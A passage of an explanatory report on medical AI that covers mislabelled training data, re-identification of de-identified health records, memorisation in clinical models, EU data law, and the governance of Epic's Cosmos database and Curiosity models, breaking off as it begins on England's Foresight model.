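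| | Has kidney injury | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label says yes | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Label says no | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Of the 925 training cases labeled positive, only 450 (49%) have kidney injury. Patients without the injury outnumber those with it 19 to 1, so mislabeling even a small share of them produces more false positives than true ones. The problem is worse for rarer diseases. At a prevalence of 1%, only 15% of the positive cases would be real.

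These labels also distort the test. A perfect model would flag exactly the 500 patients with kidney injury. Judged against the labels, it would find only 450 of 925 cases, a measured sensitivity of 49%, and its AUROC would be about 0.74 instead of 1. A second model that copied the labels, mistakes included, would get a perfect score, even though more than half of its alarms would be false. A developer who chose between them by score would therefore choose the worse model. This is why Oakden-Rayner warns against testing a model only on data labelled by the same process as its training data.

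### Do the errors average out in a large dataset?

Developers can reasonably object that a dataset of 100 million patients will contain millions of errors, but that these should cancel out. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a 2026 review, gives this some support, since it found that models built on larger datasets had higher and more consistent AUROCs.

The objection is mostly right about random errors. Call a patient's true risk of kidney injury *p*, and suppose the labels in the example are equally likely to be wrong for every patient with the injury, and equally likely to be wrong for every patient without it. The chance that a patient gets a positive label is then

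0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.05 + 0.85*p*

With enough data, a good model learns this number instead of *p*. It gives a patient with no risk a score of 5%, a patient with a 20% risk a score of 22%, and a patient who is certain to develop the injury a score of 90%. These scores are wrong, but they still rank the patients in the right order. A hospital that only needs to decide whom to check first could use the model, and more records would make the ranking more reliable.

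Coding errors can make a model rank patients in the wrong order when the chance of an error depends on the patient or the hospital. Suppose Hospital A wrongly codes 15% of patients without kidney injury as having it, while Hospital B does this to 1%. Both hospitals correctly code 90% of the real cases. A patient at A with a true risk of 5% then has a 19% chance of being coded as having kidney injury, while a patient at B with a true risk of 10% has a 10% chance. If the model's inputs reveal which hospital a patient attended, it will rank the patient at A higher, although the patient at B is twice as likely to develop the injury. Training on another million records from the same hospitals would reinforce this error.

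The X-ray errors are largely systematic. The software mislabelled air under the skin for the same reason each time, and radiologists tend to leave out the same sorts of findings. More images from the same source would contain more of the same mistakes.

Even random errors can matter to individual patients. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) describes experiments on five clinical datasets in which the researchers deliberately corrupted 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels. They trained some models that ignored the errors and others with a standard correction for them. The correction could reduce the error rate across all patients, but the corrected models still made mistakes on individuals, and a better average doesn't help those patients.

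### Other hospitals and missing patients

The two-hospital example depends on a model being able to tell where a record came from, which is easy with X-rays. Rafferty and Rajan trained a model to identify which of four public collections an image belonged to. It recognised 90% of the CheXpert images and nearly all of those from the other three, probably from differences in scanners, processing and text printed on the image.

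The researchers also trained models to detect disease on each collection and tested them on the others. One model trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection, had an AUROC of 0.94 on new PadChest images. Its AUROC fell to 0.81 on ChestX-ray14, 0.65 on CheXpert and 0.58 on MIMIC-CXR, where it did little better than guessing. The collections differ in their patients, images and labeling methods, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences.

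Results from Epic's sepsis model have varied widely in working hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version found AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, each of which had adjusted it to local records. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set its alert threshold at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss more cases. At the thresholds that catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the system.

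Wong and colleagues didn't test whether data errors caused these differences, and the mix of patients may explain much of them. The two systems with the highest AUROCs also had the shortest typical visits. Telling a patient with a sprained ankle from one with sepsis is probably easier than ranking two very sick patients.

Some patients hardly appear in the data. A person without insurance who goes to whichever emergency department is nearest may have only a short record at each hospital, and a model can easily misclassify that person as healthy because the record is short. The same could happen to Adler if the matching software failed to link her records from her two hospitals.

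Rafferty and Rajan found large differences between age groups, which they link to how many patients of each age the collections contain. In PadChest, people under 40 made up 6% of the images they used, and the AUROC for them was 0.68, compared with 0.97 for people aged 40 to 64. But group size can't be the whole explanation, because patients over 65 supplied 63% of the images and still had a lower AUROC (0.82) than those aged 40 to 64. Adding more young patients might therefore help less than hoped.

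### Who could check, and what would they find?

The people who assemble a dataset can start by describing it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that every dataset come with answers to standard questions about its purpose, contents, collection and labelling methods, and suitable uses. For X-ray collections, Rafferty and Rajan would add the name and version of the labelling software and its rules for uncertain findings. A datasheet can only include what its writers know. If ChestX-ray14's creators hadn't noticed that most of the images labelled "emphysema" showed air under the skin, a datasheet would have left that out.

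The STANDING Together recommendations (2024), to which more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, concentrate on who is in the data. Some of the 29 recommendations ask the creators of health datasets to report which groups the data cover, which are missing and any known biases. The rest ask developers to check whether a model works worse for some groups. This could alert a developer to PadChest's shortage of young patients, but it wouldn't show whether an individual patient's diagnosis was correct. The recommendations are also voluntary.

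*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023) is a broader guideline with less detail on data. 117 experts agreed on its 30 practices, which cover the whole life of a medical AI tool, from design to monitoring.

The EU has put a quality label into law. Under the European Health Data Space regulation of 2025, a hospital or other data holder can attach a data quality and utility label to a dataset that it offers through a health data access body. The label is compulsory if public money supported the collection and processing of the data. It covers:

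- documentation, including the source of the data and the formats used
- technical quality, including completeness, accuracy, consistency and how current the data are
- the holder's own procedures for quality control, including audits and checks for bias
- coverage, including the period, the population and how long a typical person stays in the dataset
- how long access takes, and whether the holder has merged or linked the data with other sources

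This goes further than a datasheet because it includes accuracy, though much depends on how the holder has to measure it. The European Commission has until March 2027 to set the technical specifications. Even a good label wouldn't show that the data suit a particular model. Billing codes can be a complete, consistent and accurate record of what a hospital billed and still be a poor guide to which patients had kidney failure.

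Clinicians can check the data more directly by comparing a sample with the original images or charts before anyone trains a model. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues propose making this a standard step, and CHoRUS already has reviewers check a sample of its charts. The sample can be small if the error is common. Oakden-Rayner needed only 50 images to show that the emphysema labels were faulty. Rare errors need larger samples, and when radiologists disagree about a finding, there may be no clear answer to check against.

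With most of these methods, the people who check the data also supply or use them. The EU regulation adds an outside check. A health data access body must investigate a label it has reason to think is inaccurate, and revoke the label if the data fall short. But the body doesn't have to test every label in advance, and in practice the reason for suspicion may often come from a developer who has already trained a model on the data.

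## How well does removing names protect patients?

Removing names stops people from looking a patient up by name. It protects much less against someone who already knows a few facts about the patient, because the dates and diagnoses that make a record useful also make it distinctive. Training a model on the records creates a second risk, since the model may retain details of individual patients.

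### Finding one person among 500,000

Suppose a database holds de-identified records on 500,000 people born over 30 years. Each record gives the person's month of birth, sex and dates of operations. A man wants to find a former colleague's record in it. He knows her birthday and remembers which day she had a common operation.

1. Thirty years contain 360 birth months. With two sexes, that makes 720 combinations, so about 694 people share the colleague's birth month and sex.
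2. If one person in ten had this operation at some point in a ten-year period, about 69 of those 694 people had it.
3. Ten years contain about 3,650 days. If the operations fell on random days, the number of people expected to match her date by chance is 69 divided by 3,650, or about 0.02.

If the colleague is in the database, a matching record is therefore almost certainly hers. The man can read the rest of it, including any diagnosis she never mentioned at work.

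These assumptions are rough, but more realistic ones don't change the result much. If surgeons did the operation only on weekdays, the expected number of chance matches would still be only 0.03. It matters more whether the man knows that his colleague is in the database. If he searched for 1,000 people and only one in 20 was in the database, he would find about 50 correct matches and 18 wrong ones, so about a quarter would be wrong. A second known date would remove nearly all of the wrong ones.

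The result also depends heavily on how precise the dates are:

| What he knows, besides her sex | Other people expected to match |
|---|---|
| Birth month and exact date of operation | 0.02 |
| Birth month and month of operation | 0.6 |
| Birth month and year of operation | 7 |
| Birth year and year of operation | 83 |

The last row is roughly what HIPAA's Safe Harbor list leaves, and it protects the colleague fairly well. But developers of a kidney alarm can't work with years alone, because they need to know what happened on day three. Shifting the dates, as the CHoRUS hospitals do, is a compromise, though someone who knows how long passed between two operations could still use that interval to identify the patient.

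Coarser dates help less if the patient has a rare disease. If a disease affects one person in 50,000, about ten people in this database have it. The chance that any of the others shares a given patient's birth month and sex is just over 1%, so those two details and the diagnosis are almost always enough to single out the patient's record, even without treatment dates.

### The Guardian's test

In March 2026 the Guardian newspaper tried this kind of match on data from UK Biobank, a British research database of 500,000 volunteers who agreed to let researchers follow their health through their medical records. Some researchers had accidentally put de-identified UK Biobank data online when they published their computer code. For the test, one volunteer gave the newspaper her birth date and details of an operation, which it used to find her record in the leaked data.

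UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, told participants that this was "not a failure of our approach to data confidentiality", because the volunteer had supplied the information herself. He wrote that to make a match, someone must have specific information from another source that they know is about the participant. He added that in 14 years of sharing data UK Biobank had found no evidence of anyone being "unwillingly identified".

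Collins is right that the data alone didn't reveal who the volunteer was. But her relatives, colleagues or employer might know the same facts without her help, and her consent doesn't make the record less distinctive. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence, because a person who identifies someone for bad reasons is unlikely to report it. UK Biobank learned only from an anonymous tip-off that somebody had listed its data for sale in April 2026.

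After those listings, UK Biobank set up a committee to investigate. Its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) found "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" on the risk of re-identification, and noted that researchers measure the risk in many different ways. The committee recommended that UK Biobank and other databases jointly commission outside research into the risk, covering rare diseases, remote postcodes, participants' social media posts, and the latest AI models, which could make searching for matches much cheaper.

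The committee chair is more confident in the covering letter, assuring participants that researchers receive no "indirectly identifiable information", such as a rare occupation or free text from clinical notes. That is hard to reconcile with the Guardian's result, which needed only ordinary facts.

### Memorisation in trained models

The committee also warned of a "reasonable prospect" that someone could get a model to reproduce the participants' records it was trained on. A model normally stores numbers called parameters rather than the records themselves, and the training software adjusts these numbers until the model predicts well. Ideally the model generalises, so that it predicts kidney failure in Ruth Adler because many similar patients had it. It has memorised something if it reveals information about Adler that it could only have got from her own record.

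*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between learning general medical patterns and memorizing a patient's record with the example of a 36-year-old patient. If the patient has weight loss and a cough, a good model should suggest tuberculosis. If the patient has only high blood pressure and knee pain, the model should not suggest tuberculosis just because this patient's training record contained it.

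A correct answer about a patient can come from records the model memorized in training or from general medical patterns. To tell which, researchers often exclude some patients from the training data and test the model on both the included and excluded patients. If it does equally well on the excluded patients, it is probably using general medical patterns.

Another kind of test, called membership inference, checks only whether a model's output reveals that a particular record was in the training set. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a developer used only records from an HIV clinic, knowing that Adler's was among them would reveal her diagnosis.

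Tonekaboni and colleagues ran six tests on a foundation model trained on MIMIC-IV, a widely used collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Given only a patient's age, the model did little better than chance at predicting whether the patient had a sensitive diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.55 for infectious diseases, 0.60 for mental health conditions and 0.62 for substance abuse. With the first 50 entries of the patient's record, these figures rose to between 0.72 and 0.75. Using membership inference, they found no statistically significant difference between patients in the training data and others.

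The rise from 0.6 to above 0.7 doesn't show that the model memorised anyone, because more patient history also improves predictions made without memorisation. In one case, the model suggested HIV for a patient with a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. In a more worrying case, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of attempts for a 48-year-old, with little information except a history of falls. The researchers recommend separate checks for patients with rare diagnoses and patients over 85, because a leak would identify them more easily.

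In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV and tested whether it would reveal a diagnosis of depression from a short extract that didn't mention it. At its most accurate stage, the model produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of attempts for training patients who had it, and in 16.8% for patients who had it but were held out of training. Training on a patient's record gave the model no detectable advantage. However, the extracts were deliberately short, so the test doesn't rule out memorisation that a longer extract would reveal.

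Stibbe and colleagues got their clearest evidence of memorisation from canaries, random markers that researchers add to training data. They trained a second model after adding the letter A or B, chosen at random, to the end of each patient's record. Medical knowledge can't help a model guess the letter, so any success on training patients must come from memorisation. The model did memorise something, but very little. Its AUROC for training patients rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549, while for held-out patients it stayed at about 0.5, the level of chance.

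To check that the test could detect strong memorisation, the researchers also overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients, and it recovered the letters almost perfectly. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), models trained on small hospital cohorts often memorise a lot, so memorisation may be a greater concern for a developer working with one hospital's rare-disease patients than for one with a national dataset.

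### Language models and clinical notes

*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports much stronger memorisation in language models trained on clinical text. The researchers used 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health to adapt existing models to diagnose disease. They left the identifying details in so they could measure directly what the models retained.

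One model reproduced 3,192 identifying items across 10,000 outputs. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. Some of the names may not be patients' names, since the example Li and colleagues give is a doctor who signed a report.

The researchers then read 200 outputs that overlapped substantially with the original records. They found 30 identifying items that their detection software had missed and 98 other sensitive details, including drug and alcohol use, test results, and remarks that a patient's daughter had provided the medical history. Removing names would not have removed most of these 98 details.

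Developers can't necessarily avoid this by stopping training earlier. Diagnostic accuracy peaked at the seventh pass through the data, but memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth.

Several differences could explain why Li and colleagues found so much more memorisation than Stibbe and colleagues. The Yale models were trained on free text, which contains far more distinctive detail than codes do, and on records from far fewer patients. They were also much larger. Stibbe and colleagues' model had about 50 million parameters, while the Yale model that reproduced the 3,192 items had 8 billion, and Li and colleagues found that memorisation increases with size. The reassuring results from small models trained on coded records may therefore not hold for larger ones.

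### Is a trained model personal data?

If Adler were a patient in the EU, the GDPR would protect her record as personal data. It would also apply to a model trained on the record, unless the model is anonymous. This affects everyone who later uses the model. If the GDPR applies, a hospital that installs the kidney alarm needs a legal basis for holding the model, and patients may have rights over it.

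The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed the question in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It rejected the idea that a model is always anonymous because it contains only parameters. Authorities must decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, two things must be "insignificant" for every person in the training data:

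- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about that person directly from the model
- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident

The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify patients, taking into account cost, time and available technology. A model that only a hospital's own staff can use may therefore pass the assessment more easily than one anybody can download.

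The EDPB doesn't put a number on "insignificant", and its standard is stricter than most of the published tests, which report averages. An AUROC of 0.549 across 228,508 patients could mean that the model retained almost nothing about anyone, which would satisfy the EDPB, or that it retained a lot about a few people with unusual histories, which would not.

The EDPB also considered models trained unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data, another organisation that wants to use it should first check how the developer obtained the data. But if the developer can show that the model is anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect its later use. A hospital might then be able to use the model lawfully, although authorities could still act against the developer for the training.

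Since then, the EDPB has drafted *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which follow the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on pseudonymised data. Under the draft, whether data is anonymous depends on who holds it, which Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) calls a "relative" approach. If authorities apply this to models, the kidney alarm might be personal data at the hospital that trained it and still holds the patients' records, but anonymous at a hospital abroad. The final guidelines will replace a 2014 opinion that the EDPB told authorities to use when assessing models.

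Legislators may change the rules again. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to Jones Day (2025), the proposal would write into the GDPR that information is personal data only if its current holder can reasonably identify the person. It would also allow "residual" processing of sensitive data, including health data, when developing and operating AI. "Residual" seems to mean data left in by accident, so this exemption may not help a developer who deliberately trains on patient records.

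The member states agreed their own position in October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. They also support letting developers train AI on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest that people's rights don't outweigh. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that many developers already rely on this argument, though its legality is disputed. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the text could change until the institutions agree.

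### Taking one patient out of a model

If Adler withdrew from a database, its operator could delete her rows, but a developer can't do the same with a trained model because her record has no separate place in it. During training, each batch of records slightly changes a very large number of parameters, and each change depends on the ones before it, so Adler's effect on the model becomes mixed with everyone else's.

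The reliable way to remove a patient's influence from a model is to train it again from the beginning without her record. Stibbe and colleagues' model, which is small by current standards, took four days to train. Retraining a large model after each withdrawal would be impractical, but a developer could collect withdrawals and retrain once a year. Every hospital using the old version would then have to replace it.

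Researchers are working on machine unlearning methods, which need less computation than retraining. They adjust an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on a particular record. Inoue and Viberg Johansson note that this can be technically difficult. The result is also hard to check, because if a test can barely detect memorisation across a whole group of patients, it can't show that a developer has removed every trace of one patient's record.

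Training the model further on other data may not help much. Li and colleagues compared the passages a medical language model had memorised before and after additional training. In one test, 87% of all memorised passages appeared in both versions. Those passages came from clinical guidelines, so the figure for patient records could differ.

*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that language models also memorise text by combining similar passages. A near-copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and standard software for removing duplicates misses many near-copies. Hospital notes are full of repeated text. If Adler's two hospitals both supplied records and the matching software failed to link them, deleting one record would leave similar passages in the other, so even retraining the model would not remove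 her information completely.

Developers can do more to protect patients before training than afterwards. One option is to train the model with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record can change the model much. The noise usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, and the loss can be greatest for patients with rare conditions, whose records are also the easiest to recognise.

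## Who supervises records pooled by a company and its hospital customers?

Epic, the American record-software company whose sepsis model gave uneven results, also runs a shared database called Cosmos for its hospital customers. In mid-2026 Cosmos covered about 310 million patients, 2,358 hospitals and 52,500 clinics, according to Epic's *Cosmos* web page. *Advancing Real-World Evidence Generation*, a 2026 paper on the project, lists the United States, Canada, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia as the contributing countries. The participating organisations elect a council to oversee the rules, and Epic runs the system and must approve any rule change. In Epic's published descriptions, patients, regulators and other outsiders have no vote.

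### What a hospital sends

Suppose both of Ruth Adler's hospitals use Epic and have joined Cosmos. According to Epic's *Overview of Cosmos* (2023), each hospital sends a limited data set on all its patients, adjusted where state or local law requires. Adler's entry omits her name but includes her age in months, county, five-digit postal code, diagnoses, drugs, laboratory results, and the timing of her admission and discharge. The software sends her past records first, then sends changes as staff make them.

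Hospitals that use Epic exchange records for treatment through a network called Care Everywhere. If that network has linked Adler's two records, Cosmos receives a hashed version of the link and merges the records into one history.

A limited data set is still protected health information, so Epic keeps a second, de-identified version for people who analyse individual records. Epic developed the method with Privacy Analytics, a specialist company, using HIPAA's expert determination route. This version omits Adler's state, county, postal code, marital status and language, and doesn't show which hospitals treated her. It shifts all her dates by the same random number of days, between 0 and 30, so the intervals between her treatments stay the same, as they do in CHoRUS. It also gives her birthday as 1 January of her birth year and leaves out diagnosis codes for events that outsiders might know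 about, such as natural disasters.

Epic's software automatically checks the data for gaps and irregularities and reports them back to the hospitals. This is a form of quality review, but it can't verify that a diagnosis is right.

### What users can see and take out

Most users work with SlicerDicer, a tool that searches the limited data set and shows only patient totals, hiding any below 11. A doctor could ask how many people over 60 with pneumonia developed a kidney injury, but couldn't open any of their records. Someone could still single out a patient by comparing totals. If 40 people have a disease and 39 of them are under 90, exactly one is 90 or older. Epic logs every search, so an auditor could notice this afterwards.

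To analyse individual records, a user needs training and certification from Epic. These cost about $800 at UC Davis Health, a participant in California. Certified users write their own programs on a virtual machine inside Cosmos. They can't export patient-level records, and Epic staff manually review files of aggregate results before researchers transfer them. Cosmos is therefore a secure data environment in which Epic both runs the database and checks the outputs.

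### Who makes the rules?

According to Epic's *Cosmos Governance* page, a council of 15 members, elected by their peers, oversees the "Rules of the Road", which every participating organisation accepts. Nobody may sell the data or use them for advertising or market comparisons. Users must state what they want the data for and who is funding them. A participant that breaks the rules can permanently lose access.

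Council members serve three-year terms. According to the 2023 overview, organisations propose rule changes through the council, all participants vote, and Epic then has to approve the result. An outside company can get access only if the council recommends it, a majority of participants vote for it and Epic agrees. So a majority of the hospitals can block a change, and so can Epic alone. (The overview is three years old, and Epic may have revised these procedures.)

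Most projects don't go to the council. When an outside sponsor pays for a study, the council and Epic check that it fits the purpose of Cosmos, and Epic charges a fee that depends partly on the study's budget. The council may also review other projects, but the overview doesn't explain how it chooses them. According to Yale School of Public Health's *Epic Cosmos* (2025), researchers must also send the council a list of their publications twice a year.

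Hospitals can set stricter rules than Cosmos does. UC Davis Health has so far allowed only projects that it funds itself, although Cosmos permits sponsored research.

### Which uses need an ethics committee?

Very few uses of Epic Cosmos seem to need oversight by an institutional review board. *Epic Cosmos User Guidelines for Medical Students*, from Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine, states that research using SlicerDicer does not require it. For individual records, the guidelines list certification requirements and stress that the data are de-identified, but do not say whether a board must be involved.

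| Use | Who has to agree | Ethics committee |
|---|---|---|
| Counting patients in SlicerDicer | The user's organisation | Not required at Geisel |
| Analysing de-identified records | The user's organisation, with certification by Epic | Usually not required by the Common Rule |
| Research that an outside sponsor pays for | The council and Epic as well | Depends on the data, not on the sponsor |
| Following up a finding in a hospital's own identifiable charts | The hospital | Exemption, waiver or review, depending on the study |

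Yale requires researchers to take a course on protecting human subjects before they get access to Cosmos. The course may make them more careful, but it doesn't include a review of their individual projects. Epic presents the lack of study-by-study approval in SlicerDicer as an advantage. It probably is one for a doctor who only wants to know how common a complication is, but that reasoning is much less convincing for a model that predicts when patients will die.

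### Curiosity, a model that simulates a patient's future

Epic has trained a family of foundation models, first called Comet and now Curiosity, on Cosmos. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) built the original models from 115 billion events in the records of 118 million adults. Researchers at participating organisations have been able to use the models since February 2026. In *Curiosity-0826-4B*, Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) describe a version with 4.3 billion parameters, about four times as many as its largest predecessor. This version's dataset covers 191 million patients, including 49 million children.

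The models generate a patient's future medical events one at a time. Suppose Adler is about to go home and her doctors want to know how likely she is to be back in hospital within 30 days. From her history, the model simulates 80 possible futures. If five of these stop before day 30 without a readmission, the researchers discard them. If 15 of the remaining 75 contain a readmission, they estimate her risk at 20%. They can use the same simulations to answer other questions, such as whether she will need a particular blood test, without training a separate model for each one.

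Discarding unfinished simulations can distort the results. The model can generate only a limited number of events, and it is more likely to reach that limit for patients who have many tests and treatments. When Nagarathnam and colleagues predicted how long patients would stay in hospital, they dropped every simulation that didn't reach discharge. This probably makes very long stays look rarer than they are.

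Waxler and colleagues tested the original models on 78 tasks, and the largest generally matched or beat models trained for a single task. Its AUROC for predicting readmission within 30 days was 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best single-task model. But it did worse at predicting every diagnosis tested in patients treated for high cholesterol, and the researchers don't know why. It had the higher AUROC for only one of six diseases when predicting who would develop them for the first time, but it did better on all six by a measure that is more informative for rare outcomes.

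The new version had an AUROC of 0.799 for readmission in adults and 0.916 to 0.942 for recorded deaths within 7 to 30 days of a hospital admission. In children with sickle cell disease, its AUROC for predicting a crisis was 0.820 to 0.847, compared with 0.915 in adults.

The test patients were a random tenth of the study's Cosmos patients, so they attended the same hospitals in the same period as the patients in the training data. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the model would work at hospitals outside Cosmos. This limitation matters less than it would for most models because Epic offers Curiosity only to Cosmos participants, but even they don't know how well it will work as their patients and practices change. Nagarathnam and colleagues write that several gaps must be closed before routine clinical use is feasible, and they call for forward-looking studies and local checks.

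The models may also have learned from doctors' suspicions, like the sepsis model that used antibiotics as an input. Waxler and colleagues' models flagged many patients weeks before their diagnosis, but the researchers acknowledge that doctors may already have been investigating the condition. The researchers didn't test whether the models work worse for particular groups of patients. Nagarathnam and colleagues compared age groups, but warn that their results may hide differences between other groups.

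### Who approved training the models?

Neither paper's main text mentions approval by an ethics committee, a vote of the participants or a decision by the council. Epic may not have needed any of these, because the records were de-identified and the rules allow uses that advance knowledge of disease and its treatment.

Daniella Meeker, a Yale researcher and co-author of the 2025 paper, lists the Cosmos Governing Council as one of her two affiliations. The council therefore probably knew about the project, but her involvement doesn't show that the council reviewed the model. Five other authors worked at Microsoft Research. Under the 2023 rules, Microsoft could have had access to Cosmos only if the council recommended it, a majority of participants approved and Epic agreed. The paper doesn't say whether the Microsoft researchers could see the records or whether the participants voted.

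In a March 2026 notice about an article in Nature Biotechnology, Epic (2026) stresses the hospitals' role, crediting Cosmos to a "trust-based governance framework" led by the contributing organisations. Epic also says that Curiosity contains no identifiable personal information and that researchers can't extract patient data from it. That may be true, but neither paper's main text reports a test for memorisation, and Curiosity has over 80 times as many parameters as the model in which Stibbe and colleagues found very little memorisation.

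It is also unclear how the ban on selling data applies to a model trained on them. Waxler and colleagues write that Epic makes Cosmos data and applications available only to health systems that contribute. Contributors have to use Epic's software, so a hospital that wants Curiosity has to be an Epic customer. Epic can profit from the records without selling them, because every useful tool built on Cosmos gives hospitals another reason to buy or keep its software. The Texas attorney general has sued Epic for allegedly monopolising the market in electronic health records (Landi, 2025, *Texas AG's lawsuit alleges Epic monopolizes EHR market*).

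### Research that Epic reviews itself

Outside researchers have used Cosmos for many journal articles, and Epic lists 250 publications in 163 journals. The company's Epic Research division also analyses the data and publishes its findings on its own website, usually within about a month. The Medscape article *Inside Epic’s Rapid-Fire Research Machine* (2025) describes how some of these findings have reached lawmakers. One 2022 study found that emergency departments tested only 5% of overdose patients for fentanyl. In 2023, Pennsylvania and Florida passed laws requiring hospitals to include fentanyl in urine screening. Epic's lead data scientist, Caleb Cox, says both legislative packages referred to the study.

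Epic checks this work. Under Epic Research's *Our Study Process*, two teams, each with a clinician and a data scientist, receive the same question and choose their own methods. They then compare results and write a joint report, which a panel of other experts reviews. Using two teams is a good way to catch programming mistakes and results that depend on the choice of method, and few journals require it. But both teams use the same records, so if many hospitals had filed fentanyl tests under a general code for drug screening, both teams could have missed them and agreed on a figure that was too low.

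Arch Mainous, a researcher at the University of Florida, told Medscape that skipping peer review to save time could release findings that are "quite harmful to people". Cox conceded that nobody outside Epic vouches for the work but said "the trade-off is worth it" for what the company wants to achieve. Brian Lobo, a doctor at the same university who worked with Epic on a study of sinus infections after hurricanes, defended its methods and said peer review also lets poor papers through. His own team could have examined about 10,000 patient visits, while Epic examined up to 40 million or more per hurricane.

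Epic's position seems to have changed. In 2020 it said that people inside and outside the company reviewed its reports before publication (Healthcare Innovation, *Epic Health Research Network Designed for Rapid Sharing of Insights*, 2020). Epic may have meant an informal outside review, or it may have dropped outside review as the number of studies grew.

### Can contributors supervise their own pool?

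Hospitals are in some ways well placed to supervise Cosmos. Their staff know how the records were created, including which codes mostly reflect billing, and a scandal would make their own patients trust them less. Because patient-level records stay inside Cosmos, a researcher who loses access can no longer use them.

Participants mostly talk about the benefits. Advocate Health (2026), a hospital group that recently adopted Cosmos, expects it to speed up research and support clinical trials, and its researchers can use the database free of charge. In Becker's Hospital Review's *‘This isn’t just hype’*, Michael Han, a hospital group's chief medical information officer, called the introduction of the Cosmos models the "most impactful thing" he heard at Epic's customer meeting. This enthusiasm is a good reason to think the pool is useful, but a weaker reason to trust the participants as its only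 supervisors, because everyone with a vote wants the data sharing to continue. Epic staff and researchers at hospitals and universities even wrote the founding description of Cosmos, *The Cosmos Collaborative* (Tarabichi, Frees and colleagues, 2021).

The larger problem is that Epic both helps oversee Cosmos and uses it. Kukhareva and colleagues write that in databases run by record-software companies, "access and governance remain vendor controlled". That slightly overstates Epic's control of Cosmos, where the hospitals have real votes. But Epic stores the data, keeps the logs, certifies the analysts and checks the output, and it is also one of the heaviest users. Losing access is a serious penalty for a university, but it is hard to see how the council could impose it on Epic.

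Participation is voluntary, so a hospital that disagreed with a use of the data could presumably leave. The 2023 overview explains in detail how to join but doesn't mention what happens to a hospital's records if it withdraws. Models that Epic had already trained on those records would still reflect them, and the hospital would probably lose access to Curiosity and the other tools.

Federal regulators can act if someone misuses the limited data set, but they have no say in what Epic or the hospitals build with the de-identified version. Adding a few patients or independent experts to the council would be a modest change, and it would help only if the council also had to decide on large projects such as Curiosity, rather than choosing which projects to review.

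### Pools that sell access, and networks that pass records on

Cosmos is unusual in banning sales. Truveta, a company founded by American health systems, sells drug makers and other customers access to those systems' de-identified records. Mayo Clinic Platform, a division of the Mayo Clinic hospital group, lets outside companies develop and test AI with de-identified records from Mayo and partner hospitals. Hospitals helped create both businesses, so giving hospitals control doesn't necessarily keep commercial users out, and it can give hospitals a financial interest in admitting them.

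The networks that doctors use to fetch records for treatment carry a different risk because those records include patients' names. A hospital generally releases a record when another organisation states that it is treating the patient, and the hospital can't easily check the claim. Epic and several health systems have sued firms including Health Gorilla, which runs a health data network, over alleged misuse of patients' records.

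One of those firms was SelfRx, which manages chronic conditions. Epic accused it of retrieving more than 100,000 records for financial gain, according to Olsen (2026) in *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*. Epic dropped those claims in June 2026, and SelfRx said it didn't know who had taken the records. GuardDog Telehealth, another company, admitted in the case to sharing records improperly, according to a headline in Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability*. Healthcare Dive also reports that the federal office for health information technology has introduced new oversight of TEFCA, the national framework that connects exchange networks.

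Epic and its customers are on the same side in that lawsuit. A hospital that suspected Epic itself of misusing Cosmos would have to challenge the supplier of the record system it uses every day to treat patients.

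## Who approved training an AI model on the records of 57 million people in England?

Researchers trained Foresight, a model much like Epic's Curiosity, on the records of about 57 million people in England. A research consortium's own board seems to have approved the project, under an agreement from the first year of the pandemic. England has supervisors that Epic's Cosmos lacks, including a regulator that can order an organisation to stop using personal data, and an advisory group with independent members that reviews requests for national health records. Apparently, neither had examined the project before the researchers trained the model. NHS England, which runs the health service and holds the data, paused the project in June 2025 after family doctors objected. It was still paused more than a year later.

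### From two hospital trusts to all of England

Researchers tried an early version of Foresight at King's College Hospital and South London and Maudsley, a mental health trust, according to NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre involved in the work. *Foresight* (2024), a paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, describes a model that used both coded entries and free text to predict a wide range of outcomes, including new disorders.

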